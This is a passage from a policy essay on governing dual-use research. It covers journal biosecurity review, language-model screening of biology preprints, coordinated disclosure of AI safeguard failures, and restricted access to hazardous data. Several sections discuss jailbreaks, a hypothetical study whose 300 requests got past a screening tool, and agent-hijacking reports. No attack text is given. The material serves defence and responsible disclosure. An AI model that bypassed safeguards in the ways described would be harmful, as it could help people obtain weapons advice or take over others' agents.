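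The discussion phase is harder to copy than the screening. *The Biorisk Management Casebook* (Greene, Brink and colleagues, 2023) examines ASM and seven other organisations, including the journal *Science* and two national biosecurity offices. Those that reviewed risky projects in depth did so through informal discussions, which they found hard to describe or standardise. None used a common unit of risk or routinely weighed a project's benefits explicitly against its dangers.

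### Proportion or weakness?

ASM's record could mean that dangerous papers are rare and its editors have handled the doubtful ones sensibly, or that the editors are unwilling to refuse a paper however dangerous it is. Other journals have similar records. Casadevall and colleagues cite a study of 127 editors in chief, none of whom had ever refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone.

However, in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, a 2015 reply to the editorial, Nightingale recalled an editor who had rejected two papers. One described a way to make a dangerous virus harder to detect. The editor rejected it because its author wouldn't make the changes she wanted, and it later appeared elsewhere.

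Editors can also reduce the danger without refusing a paper. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2014) reports that they have several times persuaded authors to redact or change details. But *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) found that editors almost always published work that could make a virus more dangerous in full. They usually asked for more information about safety precautions, which may reassure readers but leaves the method in the paper. Under US policy since 1985, the government either classifies fundamental research or leaves scientists free to publish it, so editors have had no official basis for anything in between.

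*COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* (2020) argues that biosecurity review is an inadequate safeguard, partly because journals hardly ever reject papers on biosecurity grounds. Rare rejections are weak evidence of this, since review could deter risky submissions or prompt authors to leave details out beforehand. Institutions may also catch some problems earlier. Nightingale notes that in 2015 US institutions began screening research proposals involving 15 high-risk agents, which editors who disliked being the only gatekeepers had asked for.

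The disputed cases suggest that the threshold for refusal is very high. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021) reviews several, including the bird flu papers and the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. In each case the editors and advisers eventually favoured publication. It would help to know how many papers reached ASM's committee and what their authors changed. With the editor in chief's permission, the society could also test the process by submitting a few invented manuscripts with known hazards and seeing how far each one got.

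Even a strict journal can't do much alone. *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) describes a survey of 400 life-science journals, of which 155 replied. Of those 155, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term. In 2021, most journals still had no written policy. *Science* mainly checks that authors accurately report how they managed the risk. Its representative told Greene and colleagues that researchers could avoid a stricter publisher by going to a more lenient one.

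The publisher Springer has a firmer written policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*. Under it, Springer can send a manuscript to reviewers specifically to assess dual-use risk. It declines to publish if the risk of misuse outweighs any potential benefit, and it can correct, retract or remove a published paper. Springer expects to find the risks too great only "very rarely". The power to reject a paper is useful even if editors seldom use it, because it gives authors more reason to remove a dangerous passage.

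### Why AI has no list of dangerous agents

Screening papers against a list of agents works because dangers in microbiology often have names that stay the same for decades. A paper about anthrax, for example, has to mention anthrax. Most biology papers mention nothing on such lists. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 biology preprints for listed agents and related terms and found them in 4.5%.

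A similar word search would work badly for AI. The word "jailbreak", meaning an attempt to get past a model's safeguards, appears in papers on defences as well as attacks. Searching for model names would be no better, because a large share of papers mention one and developers replace their models every few months. A word search also can't determine whether a method still works or whether the supplementary file contains the successful requests. A list of unfixed flaws in named systems would identify dangerous papers more accurately, but it would also be useful to attackers.

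Lists have limits in biology too. Greene and colleagues warn that lists can miss unusual cases and let reviewers avoid thinking carefully. Sharma and colleagues point out that AI systems can now design new proteins and genetic sequences, which may fall outside rules written around known agents. A screening list can instead cover functions, experiments or outcomes, some of which are easier to adapt to AI.

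| What the list covers | Example from biology | Possible counterpart in AI | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | A named virus or toxin | A named model or safeguard | Too many harmless papers mention one |
| Functions | A gene that produces a toxin | Code that generates requests to get past a safeguard | Defenders use the same code for testing |
| Experiments | Making an agent more harmful | Defeating a safeguard on a system people currently use | The list would cover minor failures as well as serious ones |
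| Outcomes | An outbreak or a ruined harvest | A break-in to a computer system, or help with a weapon | Somebody has to judge how much the paper contributes |

The experiments row is the most promising for a first check. The US biosecurity board took this approach when it proposed seven categories of experiment that deserve careful assessment, such as those that make an agent more harmful. Most authors can say whether they defeated a safeguard on a working system, even if they aren't experts on misuse. Questions about outcomes could then help identify the serious cases.

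*Dual-Use Quickscan* (2021) presents a web-based questionnaire for life scientists to assess their own work. According to Greene and colleagues, it covers agents and experiments as well as ecological, economic and social consequences. At an AI conference, the short form for failure reports could serve the same purpose, and software could flag answers that don't match the submitted files. If a team said its work wouldn't help anyone defeat a safeguard but attached several hundred test requests aimed at a commercial chatbot, a person would review the submission.

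### A language model reads 1,000 biology preprints

Preprint servers could screen papers before they go online, which would close part of the gap that conferences leave. medRxiv, a server for medical research, already does this with volunteer health professionals. After software has checked a paper for plagiarism, the volunteers consider whether posting it could harm the public, and pass doubtful cases to the server's staff (medRxiv, 2022). Sharma and colleagues investigated whether a language model could do similar work on a much larger scale.

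The team collected 52,713 preprints posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server. A word search narrowed these to 2,361, and the team kept the 1,000 most recent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used each paper's title and abstract to score it from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria came from US policy on dual-use research, and three concerned pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The team devised the other five to detect technical details that might make misuse easier. GPT-4.1 scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the team flagged any paper whose average score on any criterion was at least 3.

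GPT-4.1 flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers (23.2%). It flagged 142 under the pandemic criteria, 114 under the policy criteria and 53 under the technical criteria, with some papers flagged under more than one group. The share is high because the word search had already removed most harmless papers. If the 1,000 papers were typical of all 2,361, GPT-4.1 would have flagged about 550, or 1% of the original collection.

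Sharma and colleagues stress that a flag doesn't show that a paper is dangerous. A paper could score 3 on clear evidence from context alone, so a study with a sound public health purpose could easily be flagged. Their example is research on how a bat coronavirus infects cells.

As a check, they scored 500 random bioRxiv papers that the word search had excluded and 500 random arXiv papers. The bioRxiv papers averaged 0.020 across all the criteria and the arXiv papers 0.001, compared with 1.162 for GPT-4.1's scores on the 1,000 filtered papers. The models can evidently distinguish work on dangerous germs from unrelated work. The check didn't test whether they can pick out the one dangerous paper among many on the same virus, which is much harder. The low average also doesn't show that the word search caught every relevant paper. With 17 criteria, 500 papers averaging 0.020 could in theory include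 more than 50 that scored 3 on one criterion and 0 on all the others.

GPT-4.1 was also inconsistent. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement among its three runs on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Results ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, the usual standard for reliable conclusions. Agreement was lowest on routes to making or obtaining an agent (0.33) and on details relevant to turning it into a weapon (0.40). These criteria come closest to the operational detail that editors most need to know about. The figures for some other criteria are hard to interpret because the labels vary. For example, the fourth is "altered host range" in one table and "enhanced transmissibility" in another.

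Changing the model made an even bigger difference. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave the same 1,000 papers an average score of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. A journal that kept the threshold at 3 but switched to gpt-oss-120b would probably flag far fewer papers.

The study's most serious limitation is that no panel of experts checked the flags on a large scale, so nobody knows how many of the 232 were false alarms or how many hazardous papers the system missed. The system also screened only titles and abstracts, while procedures are usually in the methods section, the supplementary files or the code. The abstract of the screening-tool study, for example, would look much the same whether or not the paper included the 300 successful requests.

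Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, also found that models disagree about misuse. They asked three models to score AI-written proposals for misusing the work in 51 ACL papers. GPT-4.1 gave the highest overall scores and Gemini 2.5 Pro the lowest, with Grok-3 in between. The models agreed most about how harmful a proposal was, and less about how easily someone could carry it out. Hashemi and colleagues concluded that language models can't yet judge misuse reliably without people. The models scored proposals rather than papers, so the result is only indirect evidence about manuscript screening.

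Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well be better. A conference would still have to measure the newer models' errors on papers that experts had already judged. Until then, it could reasonably use a model's score to decide which papers a person should read first, though the score would be a poor reason to reject a paper.

### Rare papers and false alarms

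When dangerous papers are rare, even a fairly accurate screen produces mostly false alarms. No one has measured these rates for AI papers, but suppose, for illustration, that a conference receives 10,000 papers, of which 20 are high-risk failure reports. If an automated screen catches 70% of those 20 and wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,980, it finds 14 hazardous papers and raises about 299 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 20 is correct.

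People then read the flagged papers. They keep the flags on 90% of the hazardous ones and 5% of the harmless ones, which leaves about 13 hazardous papers and 15 false alarms. Nearly half the remaining flags are correct, and specialists could examine 28 papers closely. But the two steps miss about seven hazardous papers, six of which the first screen never flagged.

The table changes one rate at a time and keeps the others as they were.

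| Change | Papers people must read | Hazardous papers found | False alarms left | Hazardous papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 313 | 13 | 15 | 7 |
| Only 5 of the 10,000 papers are hazardous | 303 | 3 | 15 | 2 |
| First screen catches 90%, not 70% | 317 | 16 | 15 | 4 |
| First screen wrongly flags 10%, not 3% | 1,012 | 13 | 50 | 7 |
| Second stage keeps 70% of hazardous papers, not 90% | 313 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
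| Second stage keeps 20% of harmless papers, not 5% | 313 | 13 | 60 | 7 |

The first screen's false-alarm rate largely determines the workload. Each extra percentage point sends about 100 more harmless papers to the readers. At NeurIPS in 2025, a rate of 3% would have produced nearly 650 false alarms, or about one for each ethics reviewer. The screen's catch rate matters most for safety, because the readers never see the papers it misses, which here are six of the 20.

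Running several checks at once, as ASM does, can help with this. Suppose authors' declarations, independently of the software, catch half of the hazardous papers and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. A paper now goes to the readers if either the software or its authors raise a concern. The first stage would catch 17 hazardous papers instead of 14, but would also raise about 97 more false alarms. After the second stage, the conference would have found about 15 hazardous papers and missed five.

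Real results would probably be worse, because these sums assume the checks make unrelated mistakes. An author who doesn't recognise a danger may also write an abstract that gives the software no sign of it. A harmless paper that a model flags may also alarm a hurried reader. Authors who want to avoid attention could also learn which words trigger the filter and choose others.

The same arithmetic applies to ASM's record. If one microbiology paper in 500 were as hazardous as those in the example, ASM's 100,000 records would include about 200 of them, and a process that never rejected or redacted anything would look very weak. If only one in 100,000 were that dangerous, the absence of rejections or redactions would not be surprising.

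### Confidential manuscripts and lists of hazards

The Council of Science Editors' *Editor Roles and Responsibilities* lists protecting the confidentiality of every author's work among an editor's duties. Sending a failure report to a commercial language model is especially problematic because the company that runs the model might own the flawed system or compete with its owner. The owner needs the details, but the authors should decide how to send them, and a competitor has no right to them.

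A conference could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The two models in the bioRxiv study gave very different scores, so the conference couldn't simply reuse a threshold set for a commercial model and would have to calibrate its own model on papers labelled by experts. If it used a commercial service instead, it should tell authors before they submit, and its contract should forbid the company to keep the manuscripts or train on them.

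Screening also creates a list of the papers most likely to contain something dangerous. Sharma and colleagues released their annotated dataset and prompts so that others could check and improve the method. The preprints were already public and the scores came only from abstracts, so the release probably does little for an attacker beyond saving some searching. The team also acknowledges that people could use such tools for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research.

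A conference's own list would be more dangerous, because it would cover unpublished papers and might point to the exact file with a working method. After the 2025 OpenReview leak, organisers can't assume that anything on a review website will stay private. They should keep the list somewhere else and show it only to the few people handling flagged papers.

Deleting the list after the decisions would be safest, but the organisers would lose a way to learn from their mistakes. Greene and colleagues found that records of past cases help organisations improve their reviews and train new staff. *Science* limits access to its records, and Greene and colleagues note that such limits can make an organisation depend more on what its staff remember. A conference could delete the titles, files and dangerous passages but keep a general note of each concern and what the committee did about it.

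## Telling the affected party before publishing

A conference can hold back a high-risk failure report, but the flaw stays open until the people who run the system repair it. Coordinated disclosure, the newer name for responsible disclosure, means telling those people privately and agreeing with them when to publish. The embargo is the time between the private report and publication. Koch, Hartung and colleagues, in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, describe this approach as a halfway point between publishing everything at once, when attackers can use the flaw before anyone has fixed it, and only ever reporting in private, when the owner can ignore the report.

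### From the first report to publication

*Operationalizing Cybersecurity Research Ethics Review* explains a procedure that the University of Twente in the Netherlands wrote for its own researchers. After finishing its tests on 3 March, the screening-tool team might apply it as follows.

1. **Report.** The team makes sure it can reproduce the failure, finds the right contact and sends the company the 300 successful requests. It proposes to publish 90 days later, on 1 June, but offers to negotiate.
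2. **Acknowledgement.** The company confirms that it has the report. If it doesn't reply, the team sends reminders after 21 and 60 days and tries other routes, such as an app store that distributes the product.
3. **Fix.** The company changes the tool, and the team helps to test the change.
4. **Embargo.** Both sides keep the operational detail private until the agreed date. The team can extend the embargo if the company has a good reason for needing longer.
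5. **Publication.** The team publishes once the fix is out or the deadline has passed. If there is still no fix, it warns the company first, and it may tell the tool's users before the general public.

Supervisors are responsible for flaws that their students find, and the team keeps a record of every message. When a flaw affects many companies, a coordinating body can find the right contacts and help them agree on a date. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does this in the United States, and Twente turns to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre in difficult cases.

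Google's security team Project Zero turned the suggested 90 days into a strict limit. It published flaws on day 90 regardless of what the vendor had done. Many vendors felt threatened, but the limit proved workable. CISA set a 45-day limit for vendors that don't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable.

The team's embargo would still be in force on 6 May, the NeurIPS deadline. The team could submit the paper in confidence, but it would have to hold back any preprint that contained the requests. USENIX also lets authors delay publication after acceptance. Papers from the first review cycle for its 2026 symposium were due to go online after the final files came in on 15 January, but authors could ask for an embargo until the symposium opened on 12 August.

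### What security conferences require

For 2026, USENIX expects researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it. Authors who want to wait must argue convincingly that the delay is better for users or the public. USENIX may reject a paper if its authors neither reported the flaw before submission nor justified the delay. Authors must also state whom they told and what happened as a result.

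USENIX's rule on telling the affected party exists because attackers may find the same flaw independently, so researchers who keep quiet leave people at risk. Wanting to finish the paper first would not be a valid excuse for waiting. However, USENIX doesn't say how long an embargo should last or require the vendor to have fixed the flaw before publication.

Other conferences ask for less. Koch and colleagues compared the calls for papers of ten security and privacy conferences from 2018 to 2026. Most had no specific disclosure requirement, and none explicitly required authors to report privacy problems. The rules have not become steadily stricter. In 2026, CCS began to mention responsible disclosure as a way to limit harm, while the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy dropped a reference to it that it had included since 2022.

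Security researchers often report flaws even where the rules are vague. In a sample of papers from these conferences, Koch and colleagues found that 16 of 23 security papers reported telling everyone responsible, compared with only four of 19 privacy papers. Some authors had good reasons not to. One team found the developers had already fixed everything, and another couldn't identify the owners of anonymous blockchain programs. None of the security papers described any effort to get a flaw fixed beyond reporting it. The sample is small, and Koch and colleagues chose it by keyword, so the gap between the two fields is only a rough estimate.

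The privacy papers may be the better guide for AI research. Privacy researchers often study a system from outside, can't prove what happens on the company's servers and may not know whom to contact. Researchers who test AI models have similar difficulties, which may partly explain why none of the nine hacking-agent papers that reported bypassing a model's safeguards mentioned telling its provider.

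### How long users stay exposed

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance of rediscovering it each week and a vendor working in private needs 12 weeks to fix it. The chance that attackers know about the flaw in week *w* is 1 − 0.98ʷ, which rises from 2% in the first week to about 22% in the twelfth. The 12 weekly chances add up to about 1.5 expected weeks of exposure.

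If the team publishes immediately, the vendor might hurry and fix the flaw in four weeks, but attackers would know about it the whole time. The embargo is therefore safer, even though the fix takes three times as long. The table shows how this result depends on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Expected weeks of exposure with a private report | With immediate publication |
|---|---|---|
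| None | 1.5 | 4 |
| Rediscovery rises to 10% a week | 5.5 | 4 |
| Rediscovery rises to 10% a week, and the private fix takes 6 weeks | 1.8 | 4 |
| The vendor does nothing, and the team never publishes | 20 in the first year | 4 |
| The vendor does nothing until the team publishes after 13 weeks | 5.7 | 4 |
| Nobody can fix the flaw, and the team never publishes | 20 in the first year | 52 in the first year |

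AI tools could help attackers rediscover a flaw sooner. If a fix takes 12 weeks, publishing immediately is safer once attackers' weekly chance of rediscovering the flaw exceeds about 6.4%. Even at 10%, a private report is better if the vendor can finish the fix within nine weeks. Faster rediscovery is therefore a reason to try shorter embargoes before abandoning them, especially if vendors can use the same tools to speed up repairs.

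The case for a deadline is strongest when the vendor does nothing. Waiting 13 weeks for such a vendor adds only about 1.7 weeks of exposure compared with publishing at once, whereas waiting forever adds far more. The team usually can't tell in advance whether the vendor will produce a fix. On these figures, an embargo with a 13-week deadline is a better choice than publishing at once if the vendor has at least a 40% chance of producing the 12-week fix.

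If nobody can fix a flaw, publishing it starts the exposure 49 weeks earlier on average and doesn't shorten it. An embargo doesn't solve this, because there is no repair to wait for. A warning could still help users, so the team has reason to publish the finding without the method.

These calculations treat every week of exposure as equally bad. During an embargo perhaps one group of attackers has found the flaw, but after publication anyone can use it, so the table probably understates the value of waiting. The 2% rate may also be too high for ordinary software. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate of 5.7% a year, or about 0.1% a week, which would reduce the exposure during a 12-week embargo to less than a day.

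Users can still be attacked after the vendor releases a fix. Koch and colleagues cite research in which patched flaws attracted more attacks than flaws that were secret or public but unpatched. Users who are slow to update may therefore be in more danger after the embargo than during it.

### What is different about AI flaws

An ordinary software flaw can usually be reproduced reliably, but an AI model may fail on only some attempts. A useful report therefore has to include the model's version and settings, the date, the number of attempts and the number of failures. The researchers and the affected party also need to agree on what counts as a fix. If an updated screening tool blocks all 100 new requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 requests without a failure.

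Models from different developers may share a flaw because they were trained on similar data or because one company built its product on another's model. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* points out that researchers may not know which company to report the flaw to. It recommends that companies using another developer's model either forward reports to that developer or tell researchers where to send them.

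An embargo is also harder to keep when several developers share a flaw. If five developers each have an 80% chance of finishing a fix on time, and their delays are unrelated, all five will finish on time only about a third of the time. Publishing on schedule would then expose the slowest company's users, but waiting would leave the other four companies' users uninformed. A coordinating body with no product of its own to protect can set one date and judge requests for more time, though it can't remove this conflict.

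Published model weights are the hardest case because the developer can't recall old copies. An embargo still gives companies that use the model time to add filters or switch to another model, but extending it until every copy is safe has little point.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* notes that researchers have called for standard reports, legal protection and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. A standard report is the easiest of these to introduce, since a conference or a single developer could publish a template. A shared relay would spare researchers from contacting each company separately, but it would need tighter security than an ordinary review website because it would hold reports of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal.

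Researchers need legal protection because testing a safeguard may break a product's terms of use. Under a safe-harbour clause, a company promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Among AI vendors with a way to report flaws, 67% of those whose policies mentioned AI vulnerabilities offered some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. The University of Twente has been working on a policy that would commit its leadership to protecting researchers who follow the disclosure procedure. Dutch prosecutors have also published the criteria they use to assess ethical hacking, including whether it served the public interest and was proportionate. A student with this backing can much more easily refuse a company's demand for silence.

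### What developers accept

Many AI vendors accept reports of unauthorised access to data but not of jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined vendors' policies up to August 2025. All nine vendors that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, but only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of those. Google excluded them on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Five vendors excluded problems that researchers couldn't reproduce consistently, and two excluded problems that the vendors couldn't patch.

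These limits on what a company will pay for are understandable, but they exclude many of the failures that matter most for dual-use risk. A user who gets weapons advice from a chatbot is a danger to other people, even if the failure affects only that user's session.

OpenAI (2026) widened its own programme in March by offering rewards for reporting safety problems that aren't conventional security vulnerabilities. One category covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Researchers can report text that lets an attacker take over someone else's agent if it works at least half the time. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, although researchers can apply to join the private programmes that OpenAI periodically runs on particular dangers, such as biological ones. OpenAI may also reward reports of other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific fix.

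The 50% threshold saves staff from investigating chance results, but an attacker who can keep trying can succeed with a less reliable attack. Developers could keep the threshold for payment and still read reports of attacks that fall below it.

If no public reward programme covers the screening-tool team's study, the team should still send the requests to the company's safety or security contact. In 2025 eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, took AI reports through a separate channel that paid nothing. If the company replies that the problem is out of scope, it weakens its own case for a long embargo. The team must still consider the people the requests could harm, because a company's refusal to act doesn't make the requests safe to publish.

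### HAWK, a flaw found before anyone relied on the system

Publishing a flaw in full does much less harm when nobody uses the affected system yet. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message, and its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers. In May 2026 it reached the third round of a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to choose new standards. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview then found a mathematical symmetry that effectively halved HAWK's key strength.

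Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies of its research to US government and industry partners. On 28 July, after an embargo of between four and about eight weeks, it published a full paper with working code and announced the result on NIST's public mailing list. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew HAWK the next day. Anthropic had thanked them for helping to verify the attack, but did not say whether they had checked the proof, run the code or both.

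Criminals could do almost nothing with the code. No product relied on HAWK, and the code worked only against a small version made as a challenge for researchers. The full-size versions remained impractical to attack. There was also no patch worth waiting for, since the obvious fix, doubling the key size, would have made HAWK uncompetitive.

Cryptographers, by contrast, gained a result they could check for themselves. Outside checking exposed an error in another HAWK paper, which a different team published on 25 June. Its method would have broken HAWK much more thoroughly if several unproven assumptions had held. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes how he tried to implement the method with the help of AI models and found that one of the assumptions failed. He published his analysis on 5 July. If the team had withheld its method, nobody outside could have exposed the error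 so quickly.

The HAWK case also offers some evidence on rediscovery. An anonymous paper dated 17 July, during Anthropic's embargo, described a weaker attack that used different mathematics. Its author later credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) adds that later that week, a human reached results similar to the AI model's, though knowing that an attack existed may have helped.

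This case is a poor basis for estimating a general rate of rediscovery. Even at 2% a week, the chance of at least one rediscovery in eight weeks is 15%. HAWK was also under unusual scrutiny, because NIST had just asked researchers to examine its security assumptions. HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients of Anthropic's attack, as Saarinen notes, so other researchers had little left to work out.

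In its July announcement, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if AI found a weakness with immediate real-world consequences. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography that people were using, and they restricted the technical findings. A reviewer should therefore ask whether anyone relies on the affected system before citing HAWK as a reason to publish everything.

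### Proof of disclosure

A paper may say only that its authors "notified the vendor", which could mean that they wrote to a general support address the night before the deadline. A reviewer of the screening-tool study should ask for a short timeline with evidence of:

- the date of the first report and the publication date it proposed;
- what the company received, including whether it got all 300 requests;
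- the company's reply, or the team's reminders if there was none;
- the version of the tool that failed, and the results of any test after the fix;
- which other companies might have the same flaw, and who told them;
- any request to delay or change the paper, and how the team responded.

The records that Twente asks its researchers to keep would cover most of this. The team should send the original emails confidentially to the programme chairs and give reviewers a redacted version, because the originals would reveal the authors' names. The timeline shouldn't describe the requests themselves, because more people will read it than need to know how the failure works.

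Conferences shouldn't require a vendor's reply before accepting a paper, since the vendor could then block it by staying silent. Reviewers should also be wary of treating a reward or an official vulnerability number as a mark of quality. Koch and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers already misread these numbers as evidence of a paper's impact. Many AI failures would never qualify for a reward or a number, however serious.

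### Preventing an embargo from becoming a veto

A vendor has an interest in delaying bad news, and an embargo gives it an acceptable reason to ask for a delay. The team can best protect itself by putting a publication date in its first message, as Twente's procedure recommends. The vendor can then ask for an extension, but it should have to show what it has done so far, explain what remains and propose a new date. If the two sides disagree, a coordinating body could decide.

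The embargo should cover only what would help an attacker. If the company keeps advertising that its tool stops nearly all dangerous requests, the team may need to warn customers about the gap before the fix is ready. The team can let the company correct factual errors in the paper, but shouldn't give it the right to approve the conclusions. Researchers should read the terms of a reward programme before taking part, because accepting the money may mean accepting limits on publication.

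Conferences could print the disclosure timeline in the final paper, including any extensions the vendor requested. Readers could then see whether a delay led to a repair, and a vendor that repeatedly asked for time without fixing anything would become known for it. The chairs could remove any dangerous detail from the timeline and keep the dates.

Vendors need some protection too, because a message that reports a dangerous flaw and sets a deadline can look like a threat. Twente publishes its procedure so that companies know what to expect. It also gives researchers a template for a friendly first message, which makes clear that the team is offering help and isn't asking for money.

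## Publishing the finding while restricting the dangerous detail

After researchers privately tell the owner of a flawed system about the problem, they still have to decide what to publish. The 300 requests that got past the screening tool may still work on other companies' tools after the owner has fixed its own, so the team might want to publish its finding but never the requests. Other researchers would then struggle to check the work. Tiered access is a compromise that lets anyone read the paper and lets researchers who need the hazardous parts apply for them. Someone has to handle the applications, and nobody was willing to do so in one of biology's best-known dual-use disputes.

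### The bird flu papers

In 2011 *Science* and *Nature* each received a paper on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu passes between people. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands wrote one, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States wrote the other. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another.

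The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity what the journals should do. In December 2011, all 23 members voted to recommend publishing both papers without key details and sharing those details with researchers who needed them. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board thought the benefits of full publication, such as helping people monitor wild birds for dangerous mutations, did not justify the risk.

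The board had no legal authority over the journals, as Epstein points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). The journals and authors agreed anyway, but *Science* did so on the condition that the government provide a written plan for getting the missing details to all responsible scientists who asked for them.

At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials called for full publication. The board then reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice in March, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Members had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. *One Study, Two Paths* reports a second reason from board member Ken Berns: there was no good international system for passing on the details, and no agency was willing to run one.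 Both papers came out in full that year.

The board had proposed a middle course but no organisation to hold the restricted material and decide who could see it. The journals therefore had to choose between releasing the material to everyone and withholding it from everyone, including the people watching for the next pandemic.

### The Paraphrase Project

*Science* faced a similar choice over a paper it published in October 2025, and this time a custodian was available. The paper came from the Paraphrase Project, a Microsoft-led study of the screening software that sellers of custom-made DNA use to catch customers trying to buy the genes for toxins or dangerous germs.

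In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that publicly available AI tools could redesign a well-known toxin so that screening software no longer recognised it. They sent thousands of redesigned sequences to DNA companies for testing, and nearly all passed the screening. A White House biosecurity official who read their report at a workshop advised them not to distribute it, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*.

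The team told the affected companies in confidence, and the first fix took a week or two. To see whether fixes worked more widely, the researchers tested the software on redesigned versions of 72 hazardous proteins. In July 2024 they gave the results, and instructions for getting the updated software, to an industry group that now has more than 40 members in 10 countries.

WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the updated software still missed a small fraction of the more than 75,000 variants. Nobody made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would be toxic. Arturo Casadevall, who co-wrote the 2015 account of dual-use review at the American Society for Microbiology, told WBHM that laboratory tests would be an important check, but that treaties on biological weapons might forbid them.

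Deciding how to publish took much longer than the repair. Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the team wrote the paper within a month, then spent a year and a half to two years deciding what to include. Some of the experts they consulted thought such information should never be shared, while others thought nobody could build defences without it.

The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz gave a milder account on the podcast, saying that peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details and that this pushed the team to design an access scheme. The final paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), contains a lot of information that the team had left out of a preprint ten months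 earlier, because reviewers pressed for more detail and the team had a place to put the most dangerous files. According to Tessa Alexanian, one of the authors, some scientists had already found the preprint more convincing than other papers on AI and biosecurity because it contained more data.

### How IBBIS decides who gets the files

The custodian is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit where Alexanian is technical lead. The authors decided what it should hold by asking how much each item would help a malicious person who could already use the public AI tools. They restricted three kinds of material.

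| Restricted material | What it would save a malicious reader |
|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | Setting up the tools and generating the sequences |
| The sequences with their screening results | Finding out which ones the software missed |
| The code | Building the whole process from its parts |

Applicants give their name, affiliation and how they plan to use the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Alexanian says the committee looks for reasons to refuse people and expects to let them in if it finds none. Applicants need a reason for wanting the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. Anyone the committee turns down gets a list of reasons and can dispute them. Successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material, including a promise not to disclose it.

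In Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz says that IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and that another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could no longer do the job. His team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. An endowment is more secure than a grant because IBBIS doesn't have to persuade a funder every few years that an old paper still matters.

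However, IBBIS does not appear to have published how many requests it has received, granted or refused, so outsiders can't tell whether the scheme works as Alexanian describes. Even a short annual report would help if it gave the number of decisions, the typical wait, the reasons for refusal and the applicants' countries.

The project also shows which claims reviewers can accept without seeing restricted files. The DNA companies tested the sequences on their own screening systems and had good reason to dispute a false alarm, so their agreement is good evidence that the flaw was real. Their word that the fixes worked is weaker evidence, because they had an interest in saying so and some of their staff were among the authors. To check the fixes properly, a reviewer would need the second kind of material in the table. Horvitz and his colleagues don't say whether the reviewers at *Science* saw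 it.

### A proposal to restrict new pathogen data

IBBIS holds the files for one paper. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) calls for governments to control access to a narrow range of new data on viruses. Some news reports confused this paper, which has 12 authors, with an earlier general call for data controls. More than 100 researchers endorsed that call after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

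The concern is that AI models trained on such data could help someone design a more dangerous virus. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), cites experiments in which models performed worse on tasks involving certain viruses when developers left data on those viruses out of training. One such model improved after researchers added similar data. Leaving data out therefore achieves little if anyone can download it and add it to the model. The proposal covers only new data because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes, nobody can recall data already on the open web.

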